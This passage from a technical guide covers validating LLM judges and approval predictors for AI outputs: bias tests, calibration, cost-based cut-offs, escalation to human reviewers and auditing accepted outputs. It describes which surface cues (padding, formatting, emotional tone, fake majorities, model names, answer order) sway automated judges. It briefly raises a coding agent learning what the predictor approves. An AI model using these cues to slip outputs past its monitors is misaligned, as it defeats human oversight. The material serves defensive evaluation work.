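A cue that a judge is biased against lowers the judge's accuracy only when added to the better answer, and a cue it favors does so only when added to the worse one. Adding a cue the judge is biased against to the worse answer makes the judge look robust or even improves its accuracy, as the invented citations did. CALM added padding only to worse answers, which would have hidden the 2026 judges' bias against padding.

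For an approval predictor, this means testing each cue both on outputs the panel accepted and on outputs it rejected. In the running example, predictor Y approves 830 of 900 good outputs and 10 of 100 bad ones. Suppose the sentence about senior engineers makes it approve 20 more good outputs and 10 more bad ones. Its agreement with the panel rises from 92% to 93%, but its false approvals double. If a false approval costs $500 and a false rejection costs $20, the total cost of its errors rises from $6,400 to $11,000.

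### How fifteen judges reacted

The next table gives the excess in percentage points. A range covers the lowest and highest judge in the group.

| Cue | Eight typed models | Five language models of 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 24 to 39 | 29 to 38 | 30 | 17 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8 to 38 | 26 to 35 | 14 | 7 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 8 to 18 | 9 to 32 | 12 | 13 |
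| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 3 to 27 | 1 to 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Answers swapped | 8 to 24 | 1 to 6 | 21 | 37 |
| Name of a strong model on the worse answer | 2 to 21 | 1 to 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 2 to 14 | 10 to 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 | 2 | 16 |

Every typed model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests. On average, the typed models were biased in 5.5 tests and the 2026 language models in 4. The two groups were closer in mean excess over all twelve tests, which was 11.5 points for the median typed model and 9.7 for the median 2026 language model. The typed models did worse mainly on answer order, claimed majorities and model names.

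Both kinds of judge tended to fail on the same prompts. When a cue changed one judge's verdict, it also changed the verdict of a judge of the other kind 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Adding a second judge, even one of a different kind, therefore only partly protects against these biases.

Testing a typed model is cheap. Each model received 15,195 requests, including repetitions, and the whole set cost between $0.26 and $3.11 in the simplest format. The same set cost between $5 and $111 for a language-model judge.

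### Position

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. The evaluator tests for it by swapping the two answers and asking again.

Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but no more than 6 for any language-model judge from 2026. All eight typed models still had position bias, and five of them favoured the second answer.

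A model with a small excess can still give unreliable single verdicts. Swapping the answers changed about 15% of the verdicts of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, and 14% of those of Clef, a typed model built on it. Repeating the test without a swap changed 9% of Qwen's verdicts and none of Clef's, so Qwen's excess was only 6 points while Clef's was 14. Both kinds of change affect an organisation that relies on one verdict per output.

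A judge can also give consistent verdicts while favoring one position. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Seventeen judges were within 6 points. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, which means that one position won about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away. Yet both gave nearly the same verdicts when prompts were repeated, with test-retest scores of 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 1, because repeating a prompt measures only how stable the verdicts are, not whether they are right.

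*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences in seven languages. On a scale from −1 (always picks the second answer) to +1 (always picks the first), the judges averaged +0.14. The averages were +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French, and about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish. The bias came largely from weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.48, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were within 0.01 of zero.

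These studies disagree partly because they tested models of different ages and sizes, and partly because they measured bias differently. Two of them tested GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues found that moving an answer from first to second place made GPT-4o about 22 points less likely to choose it. Norman and colleagues measure bias as half the difference between the two orders, so on their scale that result is 11 points. They found 4.5 points. The remaining gap may come from the questions, since order mostly affects the choice when it is close.

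Harder questions can also make a judge more sensitive to order. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set that tests objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench.

A test with two identical answers can miss position bias because the judge can call a tie, which is rarely as easy with real pairs. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used identical pairs and allowed ties. None of its five judges had a position bias above 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two strongly biased judges in Norman and colleagues' study.

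Another weakness of net scores is that shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In PRIMEAPE, Qwen3-32B had a position score of −0.01, but only 68% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Some of the changes were probably noise, because Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one response per prompt.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders. With a typed model, averaging the two probabilities removes position bias because each answer appears once in each place. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, this doubled the number of queries and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Only the largest gain was clearly more than chance.

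If a judge returns only a verdict, the operator has to decide what to do when the two orders disagree. Soumik counted those cases as ties. Agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, but it fell by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar, where every pair has a clear winner and so every tie was a mistake. An approval pipeline can instead send such cases to a reviewer, which in the running example costs $15 each, much less than a false approval.

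The order and names of the options can affect a predictor even when it judges one output at a time and there is no second answer to swap. Three of the typed models always returned the first option when both had the same probability. If "accept" comes first, every such tie becomes an approval. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a study in which swapping the names of the options changed about a third of Jev's yes-or-no answers. A validation should therefore include runs with the options reordered and renamed.

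### Length and formatting

In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five language-model judges from 2026 penalised padding on the better answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell the most, from 94% to 75%. People often assume that current judges favour longer answers, as early ones tended to. GPT-3.5 Turbo did reward padding in these tests, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the padding was on the worse answer.

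Whether a verdict that changes with padding is an error depends on how the human reviewers would judge the padded output. The judges' instructions were to ignore length, so by that standard the changed verdicts were errors. But a maintainer may have good reason to reject a code change with three paragraphs of needless comments. The evaluator should have the panel read some of the padded outputs before counting changed verdicts as mistakes.

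Soumik's results from April 2026 depend on the model family. The judges compared 50 answers with versions nearly three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The score is the share of longer answers chosen minus the share of shorter ones:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
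| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's score means the shorter answer won only six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. The three positive scores are less likely to be chance. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so the judges that favoured filler could also recognise useful detail.

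Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was always below 0.011. That is surprisingly small, because with 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction. They caution that they used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring length.

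Mikhailov and colleagues compared their judges' preference for longer answers with that of human annotators. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and the annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than the annotators did. For overall quality, the judges' extra preference for the longer answer was about zero when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

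The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. GPT-4o was close to neutral in all three studies that included it, although their tests differed, with −0.04 in Soumik's, a correlation of 0.003 in Norman and colleagues' and an excess of 2 to 4 points in Lukassen and colleagues'.

The tasks also differed. Soumik's answers had the same content, so the judge had little except length to judge by, while in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues one answer was also clearer. The studies by Norman and colleagues and by Mikhailov and colleagues used natural answers, in which extra length may be useful detail or filler. If a judge rewards the detail and penalises the filler, the two effects can cancel out in a correlation.

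No strategy that Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge. A team can still measure whether its predictor favors longer or shorter outputs, and separately check its errors on unusually long outputs, where PRIMEAPE found the largest gap between judges and people.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Their scores were +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth judge, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide for most of the judges.

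Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. A more direct fix is to convert all outputs to the same format before giving them to the predictor.

### Invented citations and emotional tone

The CALM paper found that judges gave more credit to an answer with a citation, even a fake one. Lukassen and colleagues tested fifteen judges, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored the answer with the citation. The others preferred the answer without the citation, most strongly when the citation was an invented quotation.

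This may be sound judgement, since some of the invented sources were implausible and a careful reviewer might reject an answer for citing a book that doesn't exist. Lukassen and colleagues say that settling the question would require a test with real citations. An evaluator can run this test by adding a real, relevant source to one copy of each output and an invented source to another. A good predictor should keep its verdict on the first copy, but whether its verdict on the second should change depends on the organisation's rules. Looking up the sources automatically would be a better safeguard than the predictor's impression of them.

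Emotional tone produced the largest bias in the typed models. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had a fearful tone, the median typed model kept its original verdict 27% of the time, compared with 67% for a cheerful tone. The language models of 2026 were at least as sensitive, keeping 20% of their verdicts when the tone was angry.

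These figures are hard to interpret because both answers to each question were correct and differed mainly in clarity. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, so a change of verdict may have been legitimate. The same rewrites also tended to change many judges' verdicts, which suggests that some of them altered more than the tone. Without human verdicts on the rewritten answers, nobody can say how much of the effect is bias. A predictor that only has to decide whether a correct answer is acceptable might be less affected by such rewrites.

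Lukassen and colleagues split the typed models' task into six questions about helpfulness, accuracy and other qualities, as the maker of Jev recommends. An emotional tone lowered the scores for all six, including accuracy, so splitting the task didn't isolate the effect of tone. The effect also appeared in judgments with a high stated probability. The team could have another model rewrite every output in a neutral tone first, but would have to check that the rewriting doesn't remove defects.

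### Claimed majorities and famous names

Some cues come from text around the output. In the majority test, Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence saying that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Five of the eight typed models were biased towards the supposed favourite, and higher percentages had more effect on all eight. None of the 2026 language models met the threshold for a bias.

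Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6 points on this test, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, both typed models built on it, had excesses of 26 and 27 points. A team that replaces a language-model judge with a typed version of the same model therefore can't assume its earlier bias test results still apply.

To test for bias towards model names, the researchers labelled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model and the better one with the name of an old, weak model. Three typed models were biased towards the strong model's name, and again none of the 2026 language models was.

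Code review has many cues of this kind, such as earlier approvals, the author's reputation and the name of the agent that wrote the change. The simplest remedy is to remove them from the predictor's input. Putting them in a separate field is less reliable. In the majority test, this reduced the share of Clef's verdicts that changed from 27% to 7%, but raised Tev1's from 4% to 9%.

### Preference for the model's own output

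A judge may favour text that it or a related model wrote, which researchers call self-preference. This matters when the same model writes code and approves it. Self-preference is harder to test for than position bias because two models' answers usually differ in quality. If a judge chooses its own answers 60% of the time, it may be because those answers are better.

To measure self-preference, Mikhailov and colleagues compared each judge with human annotators and other judges on the same pairs. If a judge chose a related model's answers 60% of the time, and the annotators and other judges chose them only 50% of the time, the 10-point difference would be a sign of self-preference. Nine of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related model showed a self-preference of 5 to 11 points. The effect averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety.

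Models didn't always favour their own answers or those of related models. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The human baseline is imperfect because only one annotator labelled each pair, though another person reviewed the label.

Newer models still have this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. That comparison doesn't show whether they favoured their own work in particular, favoured machine-written work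 in general or failed to see why the human work was better. Adding outputs from an unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

Using a predictor from a different family than the model that wrote the output should reduce self-preference, but it won't remove errors that models share across families. In PRIMEAPE, judges from the same family agreed with one another barely more than judges from different families did. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A majority vote of those five did no better than the best single judge.

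### Biases that reviewers share

People have some of these biases too. The annotators in PRIMEAPE chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, and nobody knows how much of that preference was due to the longer answers being better. Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison measures only how much more often the judges prefer longer answers than the annotators do, so a judge with the same length bias as the annotators would appear to have no length bias.

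A bias that a predictor shares with reviewers raises its agreement score, as other shared errors do. If routine reviewers are more likely to approve a bad change when its description is long and tidy, a predictor that does the same will match them more often than one that ignores the description.

The evaluator also has to run the perturbation test on people to find out whether reviewers have such a bias. Each reviewer should see only one version of an output, chosen at random, because someone who sees both will probably notice the difference. Suppose reviewers judge 200 changes that a careful panel has rejected. They approve 30 of the 100 with plain descriptions and 45 of the 100 with tidy ones. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so measuring the bias well takes several hundred outputs. The predictor can judge both versions of all 200 in separate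 runs, which makes its bias much easier to measure.

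## Checking the predictor's probabilities and choosing what goes to a human

A predictor that returns a probability lets a team approve the safest outputs automatically, reject the worst and send the doubtful ones to a person. The team first has to check that the probabilities are well calibrated, then choose the cut-offs based on how much harm errors do and how much effort reviews take.

### Measuring calibration

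To check calibration, the evaluator groups outputs by their stated probability and compares that figure with the share the panel approved. The table shows an invented result for the running example of 1,000 outputs, 900 of them good:

| Stated chance of approval | Outputs | Panel approved | Share approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 490 | 98% | 0 points |
| 95% | 300 | 276 | 92% | 3 points |
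| 80% | 120 | 102 | 85% | 5 points |
| 50% | 80 | 32 | 40% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.023

The stated probabilities are therefore off by 2.3 points on average. The Brier score uses single outputs instead of groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an approval is 1 and a rejection is 0. An output with a stated 95% chance of approval adds 0.05² = 0.0025 if the panel approves it and 0.95² = 0.9025 if the panel rejects it. The average over all 1,000 outputs is 0.068, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

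Small groups inflate the measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated predictor gives 30 outputs an 80% chance of approval, the share approved will typically differ from 80% by about 6 percentage points through luck alone.

Lukassen and colleagues group verdicts by the probability of the chosen answer, which is a common method. For an approval predictor, this can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the predictor is 90% sure of each of 100 approvals and gets 84 right, and 90% sure of each of 100 rejections and gets 96 right. Overall, 90% of the verdicts are right, so the ECE is zero, but 16% of the approvals are wrong instead of the expected 10%. Grouping by the probability of approval, as in the table, avoids this.

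### Calibrated overall, wrong on one type

The 98% group in the table looks perfect. Suppose it consists of 400 code changes, of which the panel approved 396, and 100 shell commands, of which it approved 94. The chance of a bad output is then 1% for the code changes and 6% for the commands. A team that trusted the 98% would let through three times as many bad commands as it expected.

The evaluator should therefore make a separate table for each important type of output. Each table needs many verdicts. If reviewers judge 6 of 100 commands to be bad, for example, the 95% interval for the true share of bad commands is still about 3% to 12%.

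### Calibration and telling good from bad

In the running example, the panel approves 90% of outputs, so a program that gives every output a 90% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated. But it doesn't help in deciding which outputs to read. Its Brier score is 0.090, worse than the 0.068 of the predictor in the table, because the Brier score also depends on how well a predictor separates good outputs from bad.

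The usual measure of that ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good output gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.83 for the predictor in the table and 0.5 for the program.

A judge's confidence can be well calibrated without separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared ways of getting a confidence figure from a judge that chooses between two answers. On questions from MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.096, but its AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was only 0.48, no better than chance. The probabilities the model assigned to its verdicts had a worse ECE, 0.185, but an AUROC of 0.74. These probabilities are the better basis for deciding what to escalate, because a team can correct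 poor calibration afterwards.

The correction is called recalibration. The team collects human verdicts on a separate set of outputs and fits a formula that turns the stated probability p into a corrected one:

p′ = σ(a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)))

Here σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula, and the team fits a and b. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a stated 98% becomes 87.5%. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the outputs in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. It also can't fix a problem that affects only one type of output, unless the team fits a separate formula for that type.

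The same approach works for judges that give scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses human choices to convert the gap between a judge's scores for two answers into a probability, and these probabilities were approximately calibrated for most combinations of judge and dataset. However, in 11.6% of the comparisons with a clear winner, the judge chose the answer it had scored lower. A team using such a judge has to decide whether to use the score or the verdict when the two conflict.

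### When reviewers split

Suppose ten reviewers judge each of 100 outputs, and on every output six approve and four reject. A predictor that gives each output a 60% chance of approval matches the reviewers' approval rate exactly. But if it is scored against the majority verdict, it appears to be off by 40 percentage points, because the majority approved all 100 outputs.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration to the majority judgment is the wrong test for tasks like this. They propose measures that compare the predicted probabilities with the spread of human judgments on each item.

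The right target for the predictor depends on how the organisation will use the probability. If one reviewer from a pool would decide, the predictor should forecast the share of reviewers who would approve. If three reviewers vote independently and the majority decides, an output that 60% of the pool would approve has a 64.8% chance of passing. For decisions based on the harm bad outputs would do, the team needs the chance that the output is bad. If four of ten reviewers object because they found a bug that the other six missed, that chance is close to 100%, so the team should settle such mistakes by adjudication before it calibrates the predictor. Where reviewers only apply different standards, the best target is the share who would approve.

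Language models don't forecast such splits well. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how 100 people had labelled the relation between the sentences in each of 3,113 pairs. The model's error was about three times the difference between the labels from one half of the people and those from the other half. Its stated confidence still averaged more than 90 out of 100.

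Training the predictor on the split in reviewers' labels can help its calibration. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) found that models trained on the spread of human labels were better calibrated on difficult images of handwritten digits.

### How well calibrated current models are

Lukassen and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the eight typed decision models from their bias tests. On the 439 general questions, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.05 on a sample of this size with questions spread evenly over ten groups, so the best models were close to the lowest error the test could show.

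| Model | Average confidence | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 78% | 75% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity Decider | 82% | 75% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Jev | 83% | 78% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Clef | 93% | 75% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Clef Flash | 86% | 65% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Solar Decide | 90% | 67% | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Solar Decide's average confidence was 90%, but it was right in only 67% of cases. Solar Decide and Clef Flash both had higher (worse) Brier scores than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the reference labels, because some answers labelled worse may be as good as those labelled better.

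Clef and Perplexity Decider share a base model and were right equally often, but Clef's expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice as high. Lukassen and colleagues warn that a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing from one model to another, so a team that changes its predictor has to set its cut-offs again.

Calibration also depends on the material. On maths and science questions, Solar Decide's ECE was only 0.03. Kev 4B had an ECE of 0.10 on the general questions but was underconfident on the maths and science set, where its confidence was 79% and 99% of its verdicts were right.

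Lukassen and colleagues found no link between good calibration and less bias. The correlations between the calibration measures and the average size of the biases ranged from −0.36 to 0.40 and changed sign between the two sets of questions. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a good calibration score can't replace the bias tests.

### Setting cut-offs from costs

In the running example, a false approval costs $500 and a false rejection costs $20. Let q be the chance that an output is bad, after recalibration. Approving it then has an expected cost of 500q dollars, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 20(1 − q). Approval is cheaper when

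500q < 20(1 − q), which means q < 20/520, or about 3.8%

Without human help, the team should therefore approve only outputs with at least a 96.2% chance of being good. Many programs use a default cut-off of 50%, which would be right only if both errors were equally bad.

Now suppose a human who never makes mistakes can check an output for $15. Approving without a check is cheaper than checking when 500q is below 15, which means q is below 3%. Rejecting without a check is cheaper than checking when 20(1 − q) is below 15, which means q is above 25%. Outputs with q between 3% and 25% should go to the human.

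Human review is most valuable at a probability of 3.8%, where approving and rejecting both cost $19.23 on average. If a review cost more than that, the team would never send anything to the human.

Applied to the calibration table, these rules approve the group with 2% bad outputs, reject the group with 60%, and send the two groups in between to the human:

| Policy | False approvals | False rejections | Reviews | Total |
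|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human checks everything | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Predictor decides everything | $5,000 | $8,200 | $0 | $13,200 |
| Predictor escalates the middle groups | $5,000 | $640 | $6,300 | $11,940 |

Checking calibration by type saves more money. The 100 shell commands in the top group each have a 6% chance of being bad, so they should also go to the human. Reviewing them costs $1,500 and prevents six false approvals that would cost $3,000, which lowers the total cost to $10,440.

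### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer approves a share m of bad outputs and rejects a share f of good ones. The expected cost of sending an output to this reviewer is

15 + 500mq + 20f(1 − q)

Comparing this with the cost of approving or rejecting automatically gives new limits:

| Bad outputs the reviewer approves | Good outputs the reviewer rejects | Approve automatically below | Reject automatically above |
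|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Reviewer mistakes narrow the range where escalation is worthwhile from both ends. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the range is only 3.8% to 4.4%, and none of the groups in the calibration table falls within it. With the reviewer in the last row, escalation is never worthwhile, so the single cut-off of 3.8% applies again.

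The upper limit falls this far because redoing good work costs only $20, hardly more than a review. If a false rejection cost $200, the reviewer who is right 90% of the time should see every output with a predicted probability between 7.4% and 72%. A team should also measure the reviewer's error rates on the outputs it escalates, since those outputs are probably harder than average.

### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

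Another option is to state in the predictor's prompt how bad each outcome would be and let the model decide. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four language-model reviewers and 720 software patches, half of which had failed their automated tests. The reviewers estimated the chance that a patch would fail and decided whether to accept it.

For the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 of the patches under two prompts. One prompt treated accepting a failing patch and rejecting a passing one as equally bad, and set the cut-off at 50%. The other treated accepting a failing patch as ten times as bad, and set the cut-off at 9.1%. Nothing else differed, so the reported chance of failure should have stayed the same.

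When the cost and the cut-off changed together, the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average, depending on the reviewer. Most of that was probably ordinary variation, because the estimates also moved when Kudum and colleagues repeated the same prompt. The change exceeded that variation by 2 to 7 points, and the excess was clear for three of the four reviewers. Because the cost and the cut-off weren't changed separately, the experiment can't show which one was responsible.

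The estimates sometimes moved in the less cautious direction. In a smaller controlled comparison, three reviewers reported a lower risk on average when the penalty for accepting a bad patch increased. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral Medium 3.5 gave the cut-off in the prompt as its own estimate 37 times.

The reviewers' decisions were also worse than rejecting every patch. With the higher penalty for wrong acceptances, rejecting everything would have incurred a penalty of 1 unit per software issue, but the reviewers' decisions incurred 1.4 to 3.7. Kudum and colleagues then applied the same 9.1% cut-off in code to the estimates from the equal-penalty prompt. This lowered the penalty to between 1.0 and 1.1, mainly by rejecting almost every patch.

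Their remedy is to ask the model only for the risk, recalibrate its estimate and apply the costs in ordinary code. The team can then change its costs without changing what the probability means. When they did this and added a risk score from another model, the system accepted 58% to 68% of patches at equal costs.

At ten to one, it accepted none. Separating the steps can't make up for a weak predictor, and even GPT-5.5, the best of the four at estimating risk, had a Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The reviewers couldn't run the code. A team whose agent fails less than half the time would have more patches below the cut-off. The outcome was a test result rather than a human verdict, but the same experiment would work for an approval predictor.

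### Which doubts a human can settle

A cut-off on q, the predictor's probability, is useful only if q reflects how likely the predictor is to be right. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, used a model's confidence to choose which items it could label in place of a person. On one task about code summaries, the model labelled half of one annotator's items without a statistically significant change in agreement. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test, because a small study can easily miss a real decline in agreement.

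Confidence that a model states in words is less dependable. Lail gave GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. The error below runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2:

| Information in the description | Average error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 91 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59 |
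| Strong | 0.007 | 15 |

The model's stated confidence was highest when it had no information about the dice and low when its predictions were nearly perfect. Escalating the cases with the lowest stated confidence did no better than choosing cases at random. Lail tested only one model and one style of prompt, but a team can easily check its own predictor by comparing stated confidence with the errors in its validation set.

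A probability near 50% can mean that the predictor lacks information or that reviewers disagree. Another opinion helps if the predictor lacks information. If reviewers disagree, another opinion mostly reflects which reviewer happened to get the output, and a clearer rule would help more.

Lail built a statistical model to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and tested it on the sentence pairs. For the same number of human labels, choosing the pairs where the judge's uncertainty seemed to come from a lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing the pairs with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well, so the advantage of the more complex method is still unproven on real data.

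### Selective judging with a guaranteed agreement level

Cost-based cut-offs depend on well-calibrated probabilities. Another approach needs only a confidence score that is usually higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The team chooses the level of agreement it wants with human reviewers, and a statistical procedure finds how confident the judge must be before the team accepts its verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops such a procedure for judges that choose the better of two answers.

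Suppose the team wants the judge to agree with people at least 90% of the time and has human verdicts on 500 comparisons that were not used to build it.

1. Start with a very strict confidence threshold and count the judge's verdicts above it and how many of those disagree with the human majority.
2. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for luck. If 12 of 200 verdicts disagree, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 8.8%.
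3. If the limit is below 10%, loosen the threshold and repeat. If 25 of 300 verdicts now disagree, the observed rate is 8.3%, but the limit is about 10.8%.
4. Stop there and use the last threshold that passed.

In this example, the judge would decide about 40% of new cases, and the rest would go to a stronger model or a person. The procedure tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so it needs no further correction for testing several thresholds.

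The procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 90% agreement on accepted cases for at least 90% of calibration sets. Jung and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, a chain of three models met the target in 91.0% of the splits and decided 63% of the cases. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without allowing for sampling error, met the target in only 54% of the splits.

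Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever it gave that verdict a probability of at least 85% did even worse, meeting the same target in 0.1% of the splits. To get a better confidence score, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times with examples from different annotators and averaged the answers. On another dataset, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095.

The models are old, but the procedure works with any judge. It also seems to escalate sensible cases, since people agreed with one another less on the cases the judge declined (82%) than on those it decided (90%).

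### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers agreement with the human majority, averaged over all accepted verdicts. In the running example, even the program that approves everything could meet an 85% target. For an approval predictor, the team should apply the procedure to approvals alone and limit the share that are bad.

Suppose a team finds 10 bad outputs among 500 approvals, or 2%, and wants 95% confidence that the true share is below 3%. The upper limit is 3.4%, so the team needs more data. With 20 bad outputs among 1,000 approvals, the upper limit is 2.9%. That limit applies to the average across all approvals, and some groups could be riskier, such as the shell commands with a 6% chance of being bad.

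Newer methods decide more cases, but some offer a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* limits the error rate averaged over all calibration sets, but doesn't guarantee a high probability that the rate will stay within the limit for any one set. With a target of 10% and 200 accepted verdicts, it allows 19 errors, while the procedure of Jung and colleagues allows 14. In tests, Badshah and colleagues found average error rates just under 10%, so the rate must often have been above 10% for individual calibration sets. A team that calibrates once and then relies on the result should prefer the stricter guarantee.

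Their results also show how quickly automation falls as the error limit gets stricter. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B could decide 79% of cases with a 15% error limit, 54% with a 10% limit and only 7% with a 5% limit.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, extends the idea to judging whether a single answer is correct. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and the case goes to a person only if the judge is still uncertain. A code-review system could run extra tests instead of searching the web.

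This method needs one threshold for each attempt, and the researchers search many pairs of thresholds for the pair that decides the most cases. The basic guarantee holds only for a pair fixed in advance, because the best of many pairs may have a low error rate by chance. The researchers therefore also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. A larger change, such as a new kind of task or a coding agent that has learned what the predictor approves, can break the guarantee.

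A rise in the share of bad outputs is enough to make the predictor's probabilities wrong. If the share goes from 10% to 20% and the predictor is otherwise as good as before, the odds that any given output is bad are 2.25 times as high. Outputs that had a 2% chance of being bad now have a 4.4% chance, which is above the 3% cut-off, but the predictor still gives them a 98% chance of approval. The team would need new human verdicts to notice the change.

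## Auditing the outputs the predictor has accepted

Validation before launch covers only the outputs the team had at the time. Once the predictor is in use, people will probably complain if it rejects their good work, but nobody looks again at bad work it has accepted until something breaks. To find these false approvals, the team has to keep reading a random sample of accepted outputs.

Auto-review, which decides a coding agent's permission requests, has the same imbalance. OpenAI explains that users can open a list of recent denials and approve one for a retry, while approved actions simply run. But the software keeps session transcripts by default, so a team can sample the approved actions later.

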